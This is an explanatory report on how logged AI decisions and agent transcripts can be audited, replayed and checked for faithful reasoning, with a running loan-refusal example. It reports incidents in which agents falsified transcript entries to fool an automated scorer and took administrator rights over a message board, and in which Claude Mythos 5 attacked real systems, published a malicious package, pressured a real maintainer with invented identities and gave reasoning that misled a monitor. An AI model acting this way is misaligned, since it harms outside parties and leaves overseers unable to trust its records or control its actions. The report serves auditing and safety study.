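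METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn from the records. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

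OpenAI selected and supplied this material, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. On their first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which it found with a simple search for use of the board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

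With two sources, METR could estimate how much was missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. But most transcripts lacked small pieces and some broke off early, so the set captured a bit over 90% of that activity. An estimate from 100 messages could easily be off by several percentage points. It also can't cover messages that agents sent through other channels, which METR judged to be a small minority of the traffic.

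The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, which was a problem because the inquiry was about who did what first. METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

More seriously, agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, and it expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed several cases. Where the agents' reasoning mentioned a motive, they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts. Human investigators had to read the same files, although they were not the intended audience.

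Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot. METR also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve some further goal, and found neither. It could not rule them out, since sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. But METR argues that agents would have had a long way to go from these crude tests to tampering that hides itself, so some intermediate cases should have turned up. That is reasonable, but the argument would be stronger if people had read all the transcripts. They were so long that METR left most of the reading to AI systems, which made mistakes.

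METR also could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted transcript logs afterwards, though it detected no successful attempt. Agents could also have altered the messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it.

In the terms of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the claim "these transcripts are faithful" is contradicted 96 times. The claim "the agents falsified nothing important" is undecidable because the board could show that a transcript lacked a message, but it did not independently record everything else an agent had done.

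### What people do when they know about the log

People adapt to record-keeping too. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Twenty-two reported that employees had changed their behaviour, often by documenting their work more carefully.

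But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people "performing mass changes to information" so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues write that people may also adjust the timing of entries, describe events sympathetically, leave entries out, or falsify them. They did not count how often each occurs. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, came from an online panel, and were often describing their colleagues. The survey therefore shows that falsification is a practical concern, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

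A hash chain over the data, with an outside copy, would catch the mass changes, but not an employee who learned from this and entered the convenient figure the first time. Brandes wants decision-makers to write their reasons when they issue the decision, because a reader can't tell an honest account written later from a rationalisation.

Employees can also defeat the purpose of a record without making it false. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which staff whose employer tracks office attendance tap their cards at the door and leave soon afterwards. The door log is complete and true, but the employer is wrong to treat it as a record of who worked in the office. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. A reader could make the same mistake with the lender's four minutes and twenty-one seconds of "review". If the lender set a minimum review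 time of five minutes, it would probably get a lot of entries at just over five minutes.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts can also make this error, with much more serious consequences. From 1999, the UK Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, because its accounting software, Horizon, which did not use AI, showed money missing from their accounts. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), the prosecutors relied on a legal presumption that the computers had been working correctly. Courts convicted hundreds of people, and some went to prison.

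The Justice Gap reports that 736 people were prosecuted over almost 15 years, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. According to Computer Weekly, a group of subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court and established that computer errors had caused shortfalls they had been blamed for. That case ended in December 2019. The Court of Appeal later found 39 convictions unsafe, and the government decided to overturn hundreds more.

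The failure was one of fidelity, since Horizon's records showed money missing when it was not. Sealing them would only have preserved the false balances. The Post Office also ran the system, relied on its output and brought the prosecutions, so a subpostmaster who disputed a balance was disputing a record kept by the other side.

The legal rule was once stricter, as the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that either the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000,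 criminal courts in England and Wales have instead presumed that the computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebuttal as low in principle. In practice, the defendant needs evidence about a system that somebody else controls. For civil cases, Mayer Brown notes that Parliament repealed the old requirement in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it.

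The ministry's consultation, which closed on 15 April 2025, proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI systems. It would exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. Such a reform would cover a model's recommendation to refuse a loan, but not an officer's email about it.

The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill on 10 March 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category. Peers expected ministers to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" that would not quite address the presumption itself. She also asked how a defendant could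 make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. According to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

### Second records, sequence numbers and outside witnesses

A partial technical answer to Kidron's question is to have somebody else keep a record too. Financial auditors have long used such outside records. To test whether a company's books are complete, they start from outside documents, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for the matching entries. To test whether the entries are real, they start from the entries and look for outside documents that support them.

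The lender could do the same with the credit bureau. Suppose its log for March has 212 screened applications and the bureau's list has 215 requests for reports. The three extra requests may come from refusals that nobody logged, tests, or an employee looking up a neighbour, so each one needs an explanation. If the log had an application with no matching request, the lender would have to explain which credit report it had used. This comparison would miss any application that the software rejected before requesting a report, because it would appear on neither list.

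Dai and colleagues had a separate process keep a second record of what an AI agent did, which the harness could not write to. It logged every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record in both directions. On 84 runs with a third vendor's model, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. On an earlier set it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. In most of those, the last result of the run never went back to the model, so there was nothing to match it with. Anyone who adopts the method will have to work out such exceptions for each record format.

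An adversary can look for gaps in the comparison. The researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to get a false entry accepted. It repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 attempts of this kind passed. A stricter rule, which let each logged message match only one entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused a few false alarms.

Sequence numbers take much less work. If the lender numbers applications as they arrive, and the log has 20816, 20817 and 20819, an auditor knows to ask about 20818. There may be an innocent reason, such as a form that crashed halfway. But this only catches missing applications that were given a number, so an officer who refuses someone by telephone without opening a file leaves no gap. Somebody can also drop the last few applications of the month, and the auditor can't tell from the sequence unless they know the final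 number.

Numbering entries works better if the lender gives each applicant their number as a receipt. The applicant with number 20818 can then ask to see her entry, and the lender can't quietly reuse the number. But this relies on applicants keeping their receipts and asking. It also doesn't show whether an entry is true, since a false entry can have a correct number.

The organisation whose conduct is in dispute may still control both the ledger and the numbers, so an outside witness is needed. A company that rents a model over the internet may already have one, because the model's provider may keep its own copy of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs and found that each matched their ledger exactly. A lender that hosts its own model has no such witness. It would have to appoint one and limit what the witness keeps, since a second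 full copy of every payslip creates a privacy problem. As the July incident shows, a second record also needs protection from the agents as well as from their operator.

A witness can confirm only what reaches it. In another of the *Hearsay* experiments, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before either the model or the record received the result. The ledger of messages therefore contained the false result, exactly as the harness had sent it to the model. The ledger of programs separately included the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. For the loan, the bureau can confirm which report it sent, and a model provider can confirm what the model received and returned, but neither observed what Employee 0446 did.

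## What does running a logged decision again show?

If the lender still has everything its system used on file 20817, an investigator can check the log entry without a witness. She gives credit-screen 4.2 the logged prompt and the same file and sees whether it recommends refusal again. Engineers call this replay. It might have exposed the stale prompt, because a rerun with the logged version 31 could have given a different recommendation or a differently worded reason.

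### Recorded answers and live models

Some software "replays" a run without using the model. *NovaFabric* distinguishes this kind of reconstruction from re-execution, in which a live model receives the recorded inputs again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a design for auditable AI agents, uses reconstruction. It stores each model response under a hash of the request and returns that response when the same request occurs during a replay.

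*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a faithful reconstruction needs. The code, settings and starting state must be the same as in the original run, and the code between model calls must always do the same thing with the same input. The log must contain every outside result that affected the run, and the software must check that each stored response is matched to the request it originally answered. The model doesn't have to give the same output every time, because the reconstruction doesn't run it.

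At the lender, a reconstruction could show that a faulty program had turned the model's "refer" into "refuse", but not that the model had ever answered "refer". If the logging software had recorded a false answer, the reconstruction would reproduce it. Testing the model's part in the decision requires re-execution, which this report calls "replay" from here on.

An exact replay needs the same weights, instructions, retrieved text and random choices. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Above zero, the choice depends on random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed, so a lender that logs the seed can generate the same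 numbers again. In theory, either a temperature of zero or a logged seed should make the output repeatable.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where its output should in theory be repeatable. The company's researchers asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

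The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Rounding alone would give the same error every time, but the order of the additions can also change. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. A busy server may therefore compute slightly different scores from a quiet one. To repeat the loan recommendation exactly on such a server, the lender would need to know what else the server was processing at 10:02. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip (GPU) runs in parallel, which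 might finish in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the cause when it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

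The number 80 can mislead, though, because it counts distinct texts even when they agree. The first split was between two correct statements, since Queens is part of New York City. Tiny differences in the scores change which token the model picks only when the top two are almost tied. How busy the server was could therefore change a borderline applicant's result, but a model that strongly favours "refuse" will probably still refuse, perhaps in different words.

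Other conditions besides batch size also have to match. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt can change the output even if the server handles one request at a time. The number of GPUs that share a model matters too, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports. The type of GPU also matters, so *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that an auditor who repeats a computation correctly on different hardware may still fail to match the original.

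Engineers have been reducing the overhead of repeatable output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of a later version of the Thinking Machines method at about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each computation instead and achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant methods. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep the feature for debugging and verification. A lender that wants exact replays has to turn on repeatable output before the decision is made.

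A lender that rents its model has less control. Microsoft warns customers that responses may vary even when the seed and the reported system fingerprint (an identifier for the server's configuration) are the same. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature setting a customer sends. The lender can repeat a logged request, but the model will sample a new response each time, which may differ from the logged one.

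### Checking which model wrote the text

An investigator can still get evidence from a replay that does not match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows for rounding. The verifier has a trusted copy of the model and knows the seed. She runs the prompt and the logged output through her copy in one pass and works out which token it would have picked at each position with the same random numbers. When provider and verifier ran the same model, more than 98% of tokens matched.

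The size of a mismatch also helps the verifier judge its cause. Suppose the log has "refer" where the verifier's copy would have picked "refuse". If "refuse" scores 8.31 and "refer" scores 8.29, rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If "refer" scores 3, rounding almost certainly can't explain it, and the verifier should suspect a different model or setting. The test averages these gaps in score over many tokens.

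Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect from 300 tokens of output that a model's weights had been compressed to four bits, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. The recommendation for file 20817 and its one-sentence reason might total 40 tokens. An auditor would have to pool many applications, and the result would apply to the batch as a whole rather than to this application.

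The test also catches faults in the software around the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. A log from those weeks could have recorded the correct model and prompt in every entry. Rerunning an entry on the same faulty service might have reproduced the fault, but rerunning it on a trusted copy would have produced a different output from the one logged.

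Another method compares the model's internal values and can detect the four-bit compression from two tokens, but it shows less about where the text came from. Someone at the lender could type a refusal by hand, run credit-screen 4.2 over it, and log the internal values, and the log would pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability" as opposed to "generation authenticity". *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a hashed trace of such values before anyone asks to inspect it. A provider could still send customers text from a cheaper model and run the advertised model over it to make the trace, but it would then have to pay for the computation it was trying to avoid.

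These methods all need the advertised model's weights or the provider's cooperation. Without either, an outsider can only compare the returned text with what the advertised model usually writes. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose temperatures, hidden instructions and other settings, usually without documenting them, so an honest provider can appear to have swapped the model. *CertClaim* (2026) finds the same weakness in several earlier tests. A dishonest provider may also swap the model for only a small share of requests, which is harder to detect, so even a good test of the whole service might miss that this applicant got the cheap model.

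### A wrong decision repeats too

If the replay matches the logged output token for token, the investigator has good evidence that this model, given these instructions and this file, could have produced the recommendation. A logged seed makes that evidence stronger. The match doesn't show that the recommendation was correct, because "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement", as Khatchadourian (2026) writes in *Replayable Financial Agents*. For example, if the credit bureau confused two people, the model reads the same wrong report and refuses again.

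*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) measured agreement between repeated runs separately from correctness. Riasat gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked them to pick genes by stated rules, ten times for each version of the task. A standard statistical program supplied the reference answers. In one task, which asked for the top 20 genes among borderline cases, each model gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list matched the reference exactly, while GPT-5.2's shared about five genes with it (an overlap score of 0.14) and Claude Opus 4.5's shared none.

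In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. It also scored zero on the simplest task, where the other two had perfect scores, so it may have had trouble reading the table. Comparing its ten matching runs would not have revealed such a problem. The study covers one dataset, so it shows that stable answers can be wrong but not how often.

Agreement also depends on what the investigator compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on invented financial cases. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, about a negative trade price, it chose "quarantine" every time, but only the first run included a call to alert a human. In a compliance task, a model that never looked anything up scored 100% on both measures. When the software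 could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, so some matching decisions may not have come from the models.

The number of runs also matters. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a vendor's report of full agreement over three replays is weak evidence that the system always gives the same answer.

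### Changing the postcode

Replay becomes more useful when the investigator changes something. The lender's log could not show whether the model had refused the applicant because of her neighbourhood. To test this, an investigator can run a counterfactual replay, changing the postcode in her file and keeping everything else the same.

One edited run isn't enough. If the model refuses this file nine times in ten whatever the postcode, a single edited run will still come out differently one time in ten. The investigator therefore runs both versions repeatedly at the system's normal settings, with fresh random numbers each time. She alternates between them so that a busy server affects both alike, and she fixes the number of runs in advance so that she can't stop at a convenient moment. Here are invented results for file 20817:

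| Postcode in the file | Replays | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Another area | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The difference is 45 percentage points. With so few runs, some of that could be luck, and the usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives the margin:

```
difference      = 0.90 - 0.45                              = 0.45
standard error  = sqrt(0.90 x 0.10/20 + 0.45 x 0.55/20)    = 0.13
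95% interval    = 0.45 - 1.96 x 0.13  to  0.45 + 1.96 x 0.13
                = 0.20 to 0.70
```

The interval runs from roughly 20 to 70 points. The formula is a little crude for 20 runs, and Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 16 to 65. Both intervals are well above zero, so the postcode influences the model's output on this file. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many replays. If the investigator had tried twenty fields and reported only the postcode, the result would be weaker evidence, because about one in twenty fields that have no influence will appear influential at this level by chance.

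These results don't show that the refusal was wrong. The applicant's debt payments would exceed the lender's 40% limit whatever her postcode, so all 40 replays should have ended in refusal. The mistakes are the two non-refusals with her own postcode and the eleven with the other postcode. The model makes exceptions to the limit more readily for applicants with the other postcode. That may well be unlawful, and the lender should want to know about it, but if it applied the limit evenly, it would still refuse her.

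Investigators can apply the method to more than input data. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five ways to intervene in an AI agent's run: draw one of its actions again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent has seen, or switch to another model from that step on. Drawing an action again leaves the agent's situation unchanged, so it shows how much the result varies on its own. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. With real tools, replaying an agent that issues refunds twenty times could send out twenty more refunds.

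### Edits that look artificial

The applicant's address may appear on her payslips and in the bureau's report as well as on the application form. If the investigator changes the postcode only on the form, the file will contain two addresses, and the mismatch may affect the model's decision. In the example this would probably have raised the refusal rate, so it can't easily explain the fall, but in another case it could create an effect or hide one. The investigator should change every copy and then try several postcodes, including some from areas much like the applicant's own. If postcodes from similar areas lower the refusal rate just as much, neighbourhood is a poor explanation for the fall.

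Longer records are harder to edit convincingly. Anthropic reran edited transcripts after Claude models broke into real systems. It cautions that inserted text and simulated tool results cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour. Earlier steps that the investigator left unchanged may also influence what the model does.

### What the model tends to do and what it did

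The applicant will probably ask whether her postcode caused her refusal, but the experiment measures how the model tends to treat her file. If the two rates are exact, 100 runs with her postcode, each with its own random numbers, would give 90 refusals. Repeating those runs with the other postcode and the same random numbers would give 45. At least 45 of the 90 refusals must then depend on the postcode, because only 45 could also occur with the other one. At most 55 can, because only 55 of the 100 runs avoid refusal with the other postcode. The chance that the postcode made the difference in her case is therefore between 45/90 and 55/90, or 50% to 61%. The range is wider once we include the uncertainty from using only 20 replays.

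A log that includes the random numbers allows a more specific test. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how to rerun one past episode with an edited prompt and the same recorded randomness. For the loan, the investigator would change the postcode, reuse the random numbers from 10:02 and see whether the model still refused. The rerun gives a single answer for that decision, but the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and two sampling methods with the same overall rates could give different answers. The test also needs the repeatable computing conditions that most services don't provide.

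Rerunning a decision without the recorded randomness may show that the original outcome was untypical. In one of the Claude incidents, a model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued. The log of the original run was accurate, and the reruns added evidence of what the model would usually do.

### Models and services that have changed

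A dispute over a five-year loan can easily outlast the model. If the provider has retired credit-screen 4.2, the lender can test version 4.3, but the result won't establish whether 4.2 had a postcode effect. A model that still exists may also be inaccessible, as the main model in the July incident was to METR.

The services around the model change too. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a scheme for verifying what AI agents did, sorts what a run depends on into things that always behave the same, things that can be saved as a snapshot, and things that nobody captured, which no replay can restore. The bureau's report on the applicant is in her file, so the lender has a snapshot. If the model had queried the bureau directly and the lender hadn't kept the reply, a rerun two years later would use her current debts and might approve her for that reason alone.

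Even a snapshot may not cover a counterfactual replay. If the investigator changes the postcode, the model may try to fetch a document that it didn't request the first time. Khatchadourian notes that a list of stored replies is insufficient when an agent sends different queries. The investigator then has to make up a reply or stop the run, and she should report which she did.

The forty runs test only the model's recommendation. The lender's decision also depended on the officer, Employee 0446, who might have approved the loan if the model had recommended it, or might have refused anyway. His part of the decision is even harder to rerun than the model's. The lender could give him the edited file and ask him to decide again, but by then he would probably know about the complaint, which could affect his answer.

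## Does recorded reasoning show why the system decided?

In the invented replays, the applicant's postcode influenced the model's recommendation, but an investigator might find no sign of this in anything the model wrote. Every refusal could include the same correct statement, that debt payments would reach 46% of gross income, whether or not the postcode had changed the outcome.

Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before or between their actions. If the lender stores it, an investigator can read how the model apparently got from the payslips to "refuse". But this text is the model's account of its decision, and it may omit or misstate the cause.

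A model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. Once the model has written that 46% is above the limit, "refuse" becomes more likely. But the earlier text also includes the applicant's file, so the postcode can influence the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a model can be rewarded for a good answer even if its reasoning doesn't accurately describe how it got there.

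Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that actually led to the answer. A log can record unfaithful reasoning exactly as the model wrote it, so neither a hash nor an outside witness would reveal the problem.

### Questions with a planted answer

Researchers test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input, as the investigator did with the postcode, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way, using multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was "(A)". Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the answers using the content of the questions, and only one of the 426 explanations for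 biased answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested later models that were trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and they corrected for switches expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

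At such rates, an investigator can conclude very little from silence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the postcode did or didn't influence the refusal. Suppose also that the model would mention a real influence 25% of the time and would never invent one. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the postcode, the chance that it had an influence is:

```
0.5 x 0.75 / (0.5 x 0.75 + 0.5 x 1)  =  0.375 / 0.875  =  43%
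```

Reading the reasoning lowered her estimate from 50% to 43%. The 25% disclosure rate comes from an older model answering exam questions, so the rate for credit-screen 4.2 could be quite different, but it would have to be much higher for an omission from the reasoning to reassure her.

Measurements from 2026 also cover agents on long tasks, where there is no planted hint and the model may write reasoning for hours. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model deployed in June 2026, reported that the model often recognised that it was being tested but did not always write this down. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal values indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressions. Within two months, investigators encountered two much harder cases involving the same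 model.

### Anthropic's July explanation and September correction

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

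Anthropic had based its claim about what Mythos 5 believed on the transcript, where the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it should not have made so strong a claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the model had been reckless. The transcript had not changed, but Anthropic no longer accepted the model's statements as sufficient evidence of its beliefs.

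### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. It showed each result that the model's tools had returned during the incident, on its own, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it treated the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real the other 27%.

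The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the separate instances were asked a direct question and the original was not. But even if we leave out the 27%, the original called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. A better objection is that the context gave the model some reason to discount the signs. It had been told that it had no internet access, and a good simulation is supposed to look real.

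That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the signs are independent, seven of them multiply the odds that the internet is real by 2^7, or 128, which raises the probability from 1% to 56%. The signs in the incident weren't independent, since one very good simulator could have produced them all, so a careful reasoner would have raised that probability more slowly, but the model lowered it.

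Anthropic found this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The figure fell as the model saw more evidence that it was on the real internet, to about 15% by action 250 and near zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. The decline partly reversed later, when the agent's software replaced the long history with a summary, a step called compaction. Just afterward, the figure rose to about 40%.

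The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases the model withdrew the admission and said everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

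A second model in the incidents, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether its internet was real. In its own reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate instance labelled 66% of the same evidence as real. This comparison is fairer because the original was also considering the question, and the gap is smaller but still large. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

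### Replays with edited evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that it was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this with counterfactual replays from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. It added signs of a real system to what the model had just seen and measured both what the model wrote and what it did:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real | Replays in which it carried on |
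|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |

The sentence "this is a simulation" had looked like the reason for the attack, but after the edit the model wrote something else and attacked just as often.

When Anthropic instead inserted a more explicit line, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So whether its targets were real did affect what the model did. It seems to have treated any doubt that they were real as permission to proceed, which fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness better than July's account of an honest mistake.

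Anthropic also tested the timing of a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue what it was already doing also affected how the model read new evidence. A reader of the original transcript would have had trouble detecting such an influence, because the model didn't give "I was already doing this" as a reason.

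### Signals inside the model

Anthropic also checked the model's internal activations for signs of unwritten doubts. One tool measures how strongly these activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. When the model wrote that its environment was simulated, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample. Another tool translates the activations into sentences. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these, the translations suggested that the environment was real.

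These results are much weaker evidence than the replays. The first shows only a small difference, and the translations can include fabricated content. Translations of some of the model's later answers described it as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic pointed out that this could simply describe the text, since the model was writing a justification. Anthropic treats the findings as suggestive at most. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, so the case against the model's testimony is that it was biased and perhaps not entirely genuine, rather than that it was a deliberate lie.

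An AI's biased account of its reasoning can still mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator can easily take a similar precaution by reading what the agent did before reading its stated reasons.

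Anthropic used language models to grade most of the outputs in these experiments and could not check them all by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually skew the rates for both conditions in the same way.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was then its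 standard practice.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In its 4 August report, AISI did not treat this wording as proof of what the agent believed. It described the evidence as mixed and said it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

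In October, AISI published an experiment on this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited the summary that the agent's software had made of the agent's work so far, adding up to 16 clarifications which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then either let the model resume its task with simulated tools or asked it directly about its situation. They ran 25 trials of the task at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

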